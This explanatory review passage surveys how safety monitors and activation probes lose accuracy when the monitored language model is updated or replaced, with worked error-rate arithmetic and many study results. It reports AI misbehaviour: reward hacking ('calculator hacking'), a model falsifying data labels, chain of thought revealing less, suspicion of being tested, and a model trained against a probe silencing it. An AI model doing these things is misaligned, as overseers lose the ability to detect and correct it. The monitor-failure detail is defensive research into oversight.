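# Safety monitors trained on weaker AI models and applied to stronger ones

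## Safety monitors and what changes when the model is replaced

A safety monitor is a system that flags specified behaviour in an AI model, such as helping with a cyberattack, lying to the user, or trying to switch off a security control. Developers of large language models, which power chatbots and coding agents, run monitors because training alone does not reliably stop a model from misbehaving or users from misusing it. An alarm can block a response, send the conversation to a slower, more careful check, or alert a person.

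Most monitors are based on the behaviour of an existing model. The developer later trains that model further or replaces it with a more capable one, and either keeps the monitor as it is or adapts it. How accurate the monitor remains is an empirical question, and few experiments compare a weak model directly with a much stronger one.

### What monitors read and what they cost

A text classifier learns from labelled examples to score the text going into and out of the monitored model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) trained one classifier for users' inputs and another for the model's outputs, using synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Because a text classifier needs no access to the monitored model's internals, one classifier can monitor several models. In the experiments for *$D^2$-Monitor* (2026), a single set of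 results for the text classifier Llama Guard covered four monitored models, while the rival monitor, which reads internal states, had to be trained separately for each.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. These activations are long vectors of numbers that the model computes at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest probe multiplies the activations $h$ by learned weights $w$, adds a constant $c$, and uses the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to convert the result into a score between 0 and 1: $s = \sigma(w^\top h + c)$.

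A language-model monitor is a language model prompted or trained to judge another model's transcript, sometimes including that model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) puts the text after a detection prompt and takes a yes-or-no verdict from the reply. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) gets a graded score by comparing the probabilities the judging model assigns to two continuations, one calling the case high-stakes and the other low-stakes. Language-model monitors overlap with text classifiers, many of which are fine-tuned language models.

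Monitors differ enormously in how much computation they need. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. Kramár and colleagues point out that a language-model monitor as capable as the model it monitors can double the total computation. Probes need so little because the monitored model has already computed the activations. Replaying the text through another model to get activations loses most of that saving.

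### Thresholds, error rates and AUROC

A monitor that outputs a score $s$ needs a threshold $\tau$, the score at or above which it raises an alarm. Its true-positive rate is the share of bad cases it flags, $P(s \ge \tau \mid \text{bad})$. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, $P(s \ge \tau \mid \text{harmless})$. The two rates at the threshold in use are the monitor's operating point. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot lower either, so whoever sets it has to decide how much a false alarm matters compared with a missed bad case. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

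Researchers often report AUROC instead, which is the probability that a random bad case scores above a random harmless one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing monitors but a poor guide to how a deployed one will perform. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe, built on and applied to the open model Llama-3.3-70B, averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. At a 1% false-positive rate on the test data, it caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

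A threshold can also miss its target false positive rate when the model stays the same. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) chose thresholds to flag 1% of harmless calibration cases. They then tested their probes on new responses written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same model whose activations the probes read. One probe, with an AUROC of 0.982, flagged 3.9% of the harmless responses.

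A monitor's false-positive rate can change while its AUROC stays the same. Suppose the scores of harmless texts follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 1%. If every score, for bad and harmless texts alike, then rises by half a standard deviation, the texts keep the same order, so AUROC doesn't change, but the false-positive rate rises to about 3.4%. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, say that a monitor "fails closed" when its false-positive rate at least doubles after an update and "fails open" when it drops to half or less. In their worst case, the rate went from 1% to 15% while AUROC barely changed.

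Results differ on whether text monitors or probes are more accurate. In Guan and colleagues' comparison, the best text monitor reached an AUROC of 0.996, ahead of every probe. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) found that their probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in agent transcripts, while a language-model monitor built on Kimi K3 caught 72.7%, with thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts. Their probe was trained on more than a million labelled passages of similar material, which probably explains a good part of the gap.

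### Why developers reuse monitors

To build a new monitor for each model, a developer needs labelled examples of that model misbehaving, which are scarce. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic. One was "calculator hacking", a new form of reward hacking (earning credit in training without doing the task as intended), which appeared in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. At that rate, a reviewer sampling at random would have to read roughly 280,000 conversations to find 100 cases. With 100 cases, the developer could estimate a monitor's true-positive rate only to within about ten percentage points.

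Labels cost money even when the cases exist. Alfano and colleagues had a language model split each transcript into passages and work through a graph of policy questions for each one, which took several calls per passage. They left a passage unlabelled when the possible answers disagreed. McKenzie and colleagues noticeably improved a probe with only 32 labelled examples from the real setting. But half of those were positives, and at the rate of calculator hacking, finding sixteen positives would take about 45,000 conversations.

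A new model has no traffic before release, so Williams and colleagues take conversations from the predecessor's deployment, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. Shire and Kim describe the situation right after an update, when a deployer has the new weights, the harmless prompts used to set the old threshold, and a stream of unlabelled traffic. The only monitor available then is the old one, which takes no extra work to keep.

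### What "trained on a weaker model" can mean

The phrase covers three situations that go wrong in different ways.

The weaker model may have written the training examples, and a monitor trained on them may learn that model's style and miss the same conduct in text written differently. This can affect every kind of monitor, including a language-model monitor if it is fine-tuned on such examples or given them in its prompt. Researchers call text that the monitored model produced itself on-policy, and text from another model, a person or a template off-policy. McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe on off-policy text. GPT-4o wrote the examples, and the probe read Llama-3.3-70B's activations as Llama processed them.

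A probe's weights may also have been fitted to the weaker model's activations, a problem that only probes have. The weights pick out a direction in one model's internal space, and nothing guarantees that the direction means the same thing in another model, or even that the vectors have the same length. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, contrasts probes with text-level guardrails, which are easier to reuse across models because they don't use the model's activations.

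Finally, the model that does the judging may be weaker than the one being monitored and may fail to recognise what the stronger model is doing. This can happen when the monitor is a text classifier or a language model. For example, Cunningham and colleagues guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly with a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It can also happen with probes, because they are trained on labels that a weak model may have produced.

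Real systems combine elements from the deployed model and other models. Alfano and colleagues fitted their probe to the activations of the model it guards, Beam-501B-A23B, so it matches that model's activation geometry. But other models wrote some of the training transcripts, and a language model supplied all the labels. Cunningham and colleagues' system also has a probe on Sonnet 4.5's activations, which screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. Describing either system only as "trained on the deployed model" or "trained on a weaker model" would leave out most of its important features.

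### What an upgrade can change

Let $x$ be the prompt and the conversation so far, $y$ the text the model then produces, and $h$ the model's activations, with $b = 1$ if the transcript is bad. Upgrading the model can change five things.

- The prompts users send: $P_{\text{old}}(x) \neq P_{\text{new}}(x)$. People bring longer and harder tasks to a better model.
- The text the model writes in reply to a given prompt: $P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) \neq P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$.
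- How often it misbehaves: $P_{\text{old}}(b=1) \neq P_{\text{new}}(b=1)$. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 rates that Williams and colleagues tracked changed by a factor of at least 1.5.
- The forms misbehaviour takes: $P_{\text{old}}(x, y \mid b=1) \neq P_{\text{new}}(x, y \mid b=1)$. Calculator hacking was new with GPT-5.1, so no earlier model's transcripts could have supplied examples.
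- The internal coordinates a probe reads: $P_{\text{old}}(h \mid x, y) \neq P_{\text{new}}(h \mid x, y)$. The same sentence produces a different vector.

Only the last of these is specific to probes. The others affect any monitor, and a change in prompts alone can make a monitor fail. Kramár and colleagues tested a simple linear probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same model whose activations it was trained on. The probe missed 14% of short attack prompts and 99% of attacks placed inside very long prompts.

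A change only in how often the model misbehaves alters the proportion of alarms that are genuine, but not the monitor's true-positive or false-positive rate. This is because the true-positive rate is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless text that it flags. New forms of misbehaviour directly affect the true-positive rate, and new styles of harmless text directly affect the false-positive rate.

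Replacing the model can change which outputs count as bad. Input labels, such as whether a user is asking for malware, depend only on the prompt, so they carry over from one model to the next. Behaviour labels depend on what the particular model does or believes. For example, a false sentence may be a lie from a model that has the right answer but an honest mistake from one that lacks it. $P(b=1 \mid x, y)$ can therefore change, and an old label attached to the same text may now be wrong.

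### A million transcripts

Suppose a monitor reviews a million transcripts, 100 of which are bad, with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. After the model is replaced with a stronger one, the monitor's true-positive rate falls to 40% and its false-positive rate falls to 0.05%, even though the new model misbehaves exactly as often as the old one.

| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
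|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts caught | 80 | 40 |
| Bad transcripts missed | 20 | 60 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | about 500 |
| All alarms | 10,079 | about 540 |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | 0.8% | 7.4% |

The monitor performs worse on the new model, but the evidence is in the 60 bad transcripts it misses. These are about one in every 16,700 unflagged transcripts, which hardly anyone checks. Meanwhile, alarms fall by about 95%, so anyone watching the total would conclude that the new model is much safer. Checking the alarms by hand reinforces this mistake, because reviewers confirm 40 bad transcripts instead of 80 and waste far less time on false alarms.

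The arithmetic behind this is one equation, with $\pi$ for the share of transcripts that are bad:

$$P(\text{alarm}) = \pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1 - \pi) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

A deployer observes the left side. Three unknowns stand on the right, and an upgrade can move all of them.

AUROC would not reveal the problem either. If the scores for bad and harmless cases follow normal distributions with equal spread, the two operating points correspond to AUROCs of about 0.987 and 0.984. The monitor ranks cases nearly as well as before, but all the scores have dropped by roughly one standard deviation while the threshold has not changed.

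A fall in flags after a model is replaced can be hard to interpret. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 54,218 internal coding tasks and ran its misalignment monitor on the results. Flags for serious misbehaviour, the kind a reasonable user would strongly object to, fell from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra. Different prompts can't explain the fall, since the tasks were identical, but it could also mean that the monitor caught less of Astra's misbehaviour. The system card reports a substantial drop in how much Astra's chain of thought reveals about its misbehaviour. If every flag was genuine and both models misbehaved equally often, the counts would fall this much if the share of misbehaviour the monitor caught dropped by a little more than half.

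OpenAI attributes the fall in flags to better alignment, and some of its evidence does not depend on this monitor. In a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo put little weight on Astra's low rates of misbehaviour, because the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be under test. The improvement is therefore probably real in part, but the number of flags is not a reliable measure of its size.

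## Keeping the same probe after the model is updated

The simplest way to reuse a probe after an update is to leave its weights and threshold unchanged. If the developer fine-tunes or compresses the model without changing its architecture, the old probe still runs on the new activations without visible errors, because the activation vectors have the same length. Researchers have tested this on several model families, but mostly on models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and few of the updates made the model much more capable.

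### Shifts, stretches and rotations

Leaving out the sigmoid, which doesn't affect how texts rank, a linear probe gives a text $x$ the score

$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x) + c$$

An update replaces the activations $h(x)$ with new ones, $h'(x)$, so the score changes by $w \cdot (h'(x) - h(x))$. The activations can therefore move a long way at right angles to $w$ without changing any score.

Suppose harmless texts have a mean score of 0 and harmful texts a mean score of 3. The scores in both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33.

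| What the update does | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Lowers every score by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |
| Raises every score by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| Multiplies every score by 1.5 | 6.0% | 93% | 0.983 |
| Shrinks the gap between the means from 3 to 2.6 | 1.0% | 61% | 0.967 |

At the start, the threshold is 0.67 below the harmful mean, so the probe flags about 75% of harmful texts. If every score drops by 1, the harmful mean falls to 2. The threshold is now 0.33 above it, and the probe flags only 37%. The texts keep their order, so AUROC stays at $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.983$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

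A rotation can change the order of the texts' scores. If the direction that separates harmful from harmless texts starts along $w$ and rotates by an angle $\theta$, the gap between the two means along $w$ shrinks to $\cos\theta$ times its old size. A 30° rotation leaves 87% of the gap. The last row of the table shows this case, assuming that the spread and the harmless mean don't change. Here, the rotation lowers AUROC by less than 0.02, but it lowers the true-positive rate by 14 points.

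### Quantization and fine-tuning

Duan built probes on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and ran them unchanged on updated versions of the same models. Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Duan applied only two of the five to Gemma. The other seven updates were fine-tunes using LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. Three of these taught general instruction following, refusal behaviour and the removal of personal information. Three more were the same fine-tunes with the add-ons merged permanently into the weights. The last used QLoRA, which trains the add-ons on top of a quantized model.

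There were four kinds of probe, each built at six layers from five random subsets of the training data. Testing each probe on each updated model gives 2,520 test cells. These provide less evidence than 2,520 independent tests would, because the five probes at each layer share their test texts and there were only 21 updated models.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
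|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Duan gives a natural explanation for the contrast, which is that quantization is meant to reproduce the original model's outputs, while fine-tuning is meant to change them. Merging the add-ons made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in the model and not from how the developer serves it. It is less certain that QLoRA is the most damaging update, because the single QLoRA fine-tune used refusal data, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of data. Some of the difference between them may therefore come from the training data and not the method.

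How well a probe holds up depends about as much on what it looks for as on the update. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57.1% of cells for the privacy probe, which looks for personal information in a text. The same was true of only 7.9% of cells for the "refusal-compliance" probe, which in practice separates dangerous requests from safe ones that merely sound dangerous. These figures include the quantized models, where AUROC barely changed. Among the fine-tuned models alone, the rate works out to more than 80% for privacy and at most 12% for refusal-compliance. Harmfulness probes (35.9% overall) and high-stakes probes (21.0%) fell in between.

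Training a model on a behaviour doesn't always spoil the probe for that behaviour. Refusal training left the refusal-compliance probes nearly intact. The privacy probes did degrade, and two of the seven fine-tunes had retrained how the models handle personal information. Duan suggests that fine-tuning more easily displaces the directions for a narrow, surface-level property, like the presence of a phone number, than those for a broad one like harmfulness. This explanation is plausible but untested.

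The probes that degrade most by AUROC are also not the ones that degrade most at a strict threshold. When Duan recomputed the threshold to allow 1% false positives, the high-stakes probes had the largest median loss of true-positive rate, about 12 points, compared with 7 for the privacy probes. These figures are rough because each test set had at most about 150 harmless texts, so 1% is only one or two texts.

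### The signal usually survives

A frozen probe can fail because the updated model no longer represents the property or represents it in a different direction. Fitting a new probe to the updated model's activations helps distinguish these causes. In 42 cells where Duan did this, the new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. Shire and Kim also refitted probes after updates and found that AUROC typically changed by less than 0.01. In both experiments, a linear probe could still detect the property. Duan also restored old probes without new labels by mapping the new activations back towards the old ones.

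This evidence comes from probes that read prompts. Monitors for lying or sabotage have to read what the model writes, so these results probably overstate how well such monitors would work after an update. In a small check with 12 cells, Duan's probes lost 0.030 AUROC on prompts and 0.082 on responses.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) applied probes from four base models (trained only to predict text) to their instruction-tuned and distilled successors (distilled models are trained on another model's outputs). The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts turned by 17° to 35°. The four largest turns, all from distillation, came with AUROC changes between −0.011 and +0.010, and the two smallest came with slight improvements. The angle therefore does not reliably indicate whether a probe still ranks prompts well, roughly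 as the cosine arithmetic would suggest. On the distilled models, however, the old probes at their default threshold flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

### When the threshold stops fitting

Shire and Kim measured that problem on 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and applied both unchanged to the updated model. Two of the updates were tested on two datasets, giving 18 update-dataset pairs. Harmfulness was a label on the prompt, so the correct answers didn't change with the model.

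The first nine cells mostly compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version. In eight of them, the probe failed closed, and false positives at least doubled. The other nine cover updates between releases of instruction-tuned models and steps within post-training (the training that turns a base model into an assistant). Among these, the probe failed closed in two and failed open in one, and false positives stayed within a factor of two in the other six. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

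Turning a base model into an assistant changed the false-positive rate more than the later steps of post-training did, which changed it by only about 20% or less. Some of the difference may come from prompt formatting. In the base-to-assistant comparisons, Shire and Kim gave the instruction-tuned models plain text, without the chat formatting those models normally receive.

Two updates to the same family, Mistral-7B, show how differently a frozen probe can fail.

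| | Base v0.1 to Instruct v0.1 | Instruct v0.1 to Instruct v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts flagged | 1.01% → 15.12% | about 1% → about 0.06% |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 39.6% → 79.1% | 73.8% → 36.5% |
| AUROC | 0.917 → 0.911 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first case, the update had the same effect as a much lower threshold, so the probe also caught twice as many harmful prompts, which a developer could mistake for an improvement. When Shire and Kim reset the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the new model, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful ones, slightly fewer than before the update. The extra false alarms especially affected harmless prompts with alarming wording. At a nearby layer, the share of these that a probe flagged rose from 5.3% to 48.0%, an increase users would quickly notice.

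The second case would draw no complaints. Out of 1,000 harmful prompts, the probe caught 738 on Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 and 365 on v0.2, while false alarms almost disappeared. These figures closely match the worked example in which every score drops by one standard deviation and the detection rate falls from 75% to 37%, with AUROC unchanged. Formatting can't be the cause, because the prompts were formatted the same way for both versions. The new release also changed how the model encodes each word's position and how far back its attention reaches, and Shire and Kim could not separate the effects of these changes from that of the new weights.

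This was the only one of the 18 cells to fail open, but the count depends on where the probe reads. The main results average the activations over the prompt's tokens. When Shire and Kim read only the last position of the formatted prompt, three of the nine updates in the second group failed open and none failed closed. In the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the false-positive rate rose to 2.3 times its old value with averaging but fell to half its old value with the last position. Some of the last-position probes also used different layers, so the reading position may not be the whole cause. Still, a developer can't infer the direction of failure from the update alone.

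A looser threshold helps a little. At a 5% false-positive target, five of the 18 cells failed closed and one failed open. Part of the improvement is arithmetic, because the half-standard-deviation rise that more than triples a 1% false-positive rate multiplies a 5% rate by only two and a half, to 12.6%. The looser monitor's rate changes less in relative terms, but it produces many more extra false alarms.

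The two papers report different AUROC losses. Nearly half of Duan's LoRA cells lost at least 0.05, while none of Shire and Kim's 18 cells came close to that, and even their LoRA fine-tunes had a median loss of only about 0.009. Neither paper explains the difference, but some of it may come from how the probes were built. Shire and Kim trained on 3,200 prompts, averaged over tokens and chose the layer that worked best on the old model. Duan trained on about 600 texts at most, read only the last token and included six fixed layers regardless of how well they worked. When Shire and Kim read the last token instead, the largest change in AUROC in their second group rose from under 0.005 to 0.048. At layers other than the chosen one, they saw losses of up to 0.106. A developer may therefore be able to make a probe more durable by averaging over tokens and choosing the layer that works best on the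 old model.

### The two-moment model

Shire and Kim found that two numbers describe most of the change in the false-positive rate: the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless scores (the first two "moments" of the distribution, loosely speaking). Call them $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ before the update and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it. The model takes each old score $s$ and moves it to

$$\tilde{s} = \mu_1 + (s - \mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

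It then counts how many of the moved scores reach the old threshold. Moving the scores changes only the centre and width of their distribution and keeps its shape, including any unusually long tail.

For example, suppose the mean of the harmless scores rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.2. A harmless text now reaches the threshold of 2.33 if its old score was at least $(2.33 - 0.5)/1.2 \approx 1.53$. If the scores follow a bell curve, 6.4% of harmless texts now trigger false alarms. The shift in the mean alone would have given 3.4%, so the 20% increase in standard deviation nearly doubles the false alarms.

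Shire and Kim recorded predictions about how well the model would do before scoring their second group of updates. The model came within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5% of 63 cells (nine updates at seven layers each), compared with 73.0% for a version that allowed only a shift. Many of these cells had barely changed, which makes the test easy. In the 22 cells that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model was that accurate in 77.3% and the shift-only version in 40.9%.

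The model explains a change only after the fact, because it reproduces the false-positive rate on a set of prompts from those same prompts' new scores. It does not cover harmful prompts. A related check, which estimates the new false-positive rate from stored harmless prompts, is more useful in practice.

*Feature Drift*, by Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, offers a possible reason why the centre and width of the scores would change while the probe keeps ranking texts well. They argue that the features a model uses stay largely relevant after fine-tuning, but the distribution of their activations changes. A probe built on such features would still respond to the right thing, but with a different typical strength.

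Shire and Kim also ran controlled fine-tunes of the Mistral-7B v0.1 base model to see which training data changes the scores most. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset, the false-positive rate was off its target by a factor of about 10, averaged across layers. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the factor was about 1.6. Further training didn't make either error worse. Each result comes from a single training run.

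The safety fine-tune moved the average harmless activation by 51, with each coordinate measured in standard deviations. The cosine between that movement and the probe's direction was 0.041, so the activation moved about 2.1 towards the probe's harmful side. The Alpaca fine-tune moved the average activation by 29, with a cosine of −0.001, so there was almost no movement along the probe's direction. In both cases nearly all the movement was at right angles to that direction, and only the small remainder affected the threshold. Shire and Kim suggest, as an interpretation, that safety training pushes harmless prompts towards the harmful side.

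### Frozen and refitted probes during reinforcement learning

Much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding has come from reinforcement learning, so a probe that still works after instruction tuning may fail on the models developers care about most. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. They used a task unrelated to safety, in which the prompt pairs a list of names with a list of words and the probe reads which word belongs to the name in the final question.

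A probe frozen at the start fell from 86.4% accuracy to 71.4%, while probes refitted at each checkpoint fell to 79.2%. Refitting recovered about half the loss, whereas Duan's refitted probes recovered nearly all of it. The remaining loss could be information the model no longer represents in a form a linear probe can read, and the model itself did get worse at answering these questions, from 59% to 51% on lists of ten. However, another measurement in the same paper showed no clear decline in refitted probes, and Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the gap between frozen and refitted probes doesn't distinguish rotation from lost information.

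*The Probe Went Silent*, a blog post by bigsnarfdude (2026), gives a second-hand report of a much worse result for a safety probe. It cites a figure in a paper on models that learn to evade deception detectors. After ordinary reinforcement learning on code, with no penalty for triggering the detector, AUROC in an off-domain test fell from 0.991 to 0.376. A value below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rank honest cases above deceptive ones, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

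Training a model directly against a frozen probe also defeats the probe. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the probe's penalty fell to zero while the model kept complying with harmful requests, although newly fitted probes could still detect the harmfulness.

### Why simulated drift looks so much worse

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report that drift of 1% to 2% reduces a safety classifier to chance performance, a far more alarming conclusion than that of the studies of instruction tuning and new releases. Their classifiers detected toxic comments from the final-token activations of Qwen-0.6B and Qwen-4B-Instruct, scaled to a length of 1. They produced the drift by adding random noise to the activations and rescaling them, without updating either model, and then ran the old classifier.

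When the noise setting $\sigma$ was below 0.01, AUROC fell by less than 5%. At 0.028, it had dropped to 0.50, from an initial range of 0.85 to 0.90. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its mistakes with a confidence above 0.8, so monitoring its confidence would have revealed very little.

The random noise defined by Sahoo and colleagues' equation is much larger than the 2% they describe. In the equation, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, so noise in 896 coordinates has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt{896}$. For $\sigma = 0.02$ that is 0.60, or 60% of the activation's length, enough to turn it by about 31°. They describe the change as 2% of the length and about 1°, which would be right only if the entire noise vector had a length of 0.02.

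Real updates also move activations a long way, so the size of the movement can't be the whole explanation. Shire and Kim's nine LoRA fine-tunes moved the average harmless activation by a quarter to nine-tenths of a standard deviation in a typical coordinate, with little effect on AUROC. A real update can move the activations of many texts in much the same direction, which preserves the order of their scores. Random noise moves each text's activations separately, so harmful texts can end up scoring below harmless ones. In the worked example, lowering every score by 1 leaves AUROC at 0.983, but adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers it to 0.933.

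Sahoo and colleagues also report that the probe's performance collapsed when they added one fixed vector to every activation. This result is hard to reconcile with their equations, because a fixed vector shifts every linear score by the same amount and the rescaling afterwards should change little. They acknowledge in their appendix that real updates may cause a different kind of drift.

They also conclude that instruction tuning makes a model harder to guard, because toxic and harmless comments overlapped more in Qwen-4B-Instruct than in Qwen-0.6B. But those two models differ in size as well as training. Shire and Kim compared base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same size and found that refitted probes separated harmful from harmless prompts slightly better after instruction tuning, by a median of 0.006 AUROC.

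## Moving a probe to a model with different internals

A frozen probe can at least run on an updated model if the architecture stays the same. If the successor has different internals, the developer has to translate the probe first. The two main ways to do this without labels from the new model are to fit a map between the two models' activation spaces and to describe each text by how it relates to a fixed list of other texts. Both methods can keep most of a probe's accuracy, but the losses are larger and harder to predict when the label depends on what the model itself does.

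### Why copying the weights fails

A linear probe has one weight for each coordinate of an activation. Qwen3-4B's activations have 2,560 coordinates and Llama 3.1 8B's have 4,096, so a probe trained on one model can't score the other's activations. The models also have different numbers of layers (36 and 32), so a layer in one has no exact counterpart in the other.

A probe copied to another model can fail even when the two models have matching sizes, because training starts from random numbers and nothing ties a property to a particular coordinate. If someone rotated all of a model's activations and adjusted its weights to compensate, the model would write the same text, but a probe fitted before the rotation would stop working. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) copied probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B,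 which both have 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates. On multiple-choice questions, the copied probes averaged an AUROC of 0.480, while probes tested on the model they were trained on averaged 0.966. Some copied probes did far worse than chance, with AUROCs as low as 0.196.

### Carrying a probe through a learned map

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) traces the idea of a learned map to 2013 work on word translation, which used a small bilingual dictionary to fit a linear map between two languages' word vectors. Later researchers restricted the map to a rotation. For two language models, an anchor set replaces the dictionary. Running each anchor text through both models gives a pair of activations that represent the same text.

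Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, used 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They read the activation at the last token, about 60% of the way through each model's layers. To carry a probe $w_A$ from an old model A to a new model B:

1. Run the anchors through both models and subtract each model's average activation, which leaves pairs $a_i$ and $b_i$.
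2. Find the rotation $R$ that minimises $\sum_i \lVert b_i - R a_i \rVert^2$.
3. Rotate the probe: $w_B = R\,w_A$.
4. Score each new text as $w_B \cdot (h_B - \mu_B)$, where $\mu_B$ is model B's average anchor activation.
5. Choose a new threshold using harmless texts that model B has processed.

Step 2 is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Its exact solution is $R = U V^\top$, where $U \Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $\sum_i b_i a_i^\top$. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses the same method to align a model's activations for different languages, and notes that a rotation preserves distances and can be undone, so it discards no information. When the two models have different widths, no true rotation exists, so Alpman and Altun use a version that places one space inside the other without stretching it. With 600 anchors, this map covers at most 599 dimensions and ignores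 the rest.

Here is a two-dimensional example in which the averages are already zero.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Anchor 3 | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| New text | (1.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 1.5) |

Model B's activations are model A's turned 90° anticlockwise, and the three anchors are enough to recover that rotation. Suppose model A's probe is (1, 0), which gives the new text a score of 1.5. If copied unchanged to model B, the probe would give the text a score of −0.5. Rotating the probe in the same way turns it into (0, 1), which gives 1.5 again. Real models match only approximately, so a transferred probe usually loses some accuracy.

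A ridge map is less restricted. It can stretch and shrink the space as well as rotate it, with a penalty on large entries to limit overfitting. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain which way such a map has to run. Suppose $M$ predicts the old model's activations from the new model's, so that $h_A \approx M h_B + c$. Then

$$w_A \cdot h_A \approx w_A \cdot (M h_B + c) = (M^\top w_A) \cdot h_B + \text{constant}$$

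The new probe is therefore $M^\top w_A$, where $M$ maps the new model back to the old one. For a full rotation, the map in either direction gives the same probe.

Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 neutral texts to fit ridge maps between three models from different families, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Their carried probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of above-chance AUROC, which is the carried probe's AUROC minus 0.5, divided by the same quantity for the new model's own probe. This measure can overstate how well a probe transfers when both probes are close to perfect. The same probes kept only 65% to 79% of the gap between the classes, measured in standard deviations.

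An earlier experiment moved a probe from a smaller model to a larger one. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted linear maps with an offset in both directions between models of the same family, with a penalty when one map failed to undo the other. They mapped Pythia-160M's activations into Pythia-70M's space and applied the smaller model's probe there. Across eight yes-or-no classification datasets, that probe was nearly as accurate as the larger model's own.

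Both Pythia models are very small by current standards, and they share training data and a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). Chen and colleagues also found a limit that matters more as the gap between models grows. When they mapped Gemma-2-9B's activations into the space of Gemma-2-2B and back, the larger model's prediction loss rose by 13%. The same round trip starting from the smaller model raised its loss by less than 1%. The larger model's activations evidently contain information that is lost in this mapping, and a probe transferred from the smaller model can't detect it.

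### What a carried probe keeps

Alpman and Altun tested probes on six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, two Gemma 4 models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. These models form 30 ordered pairs. The table covers the first 12 pairs and shows results for mean-difference probes, which point from the average activation of one class to that of the other.

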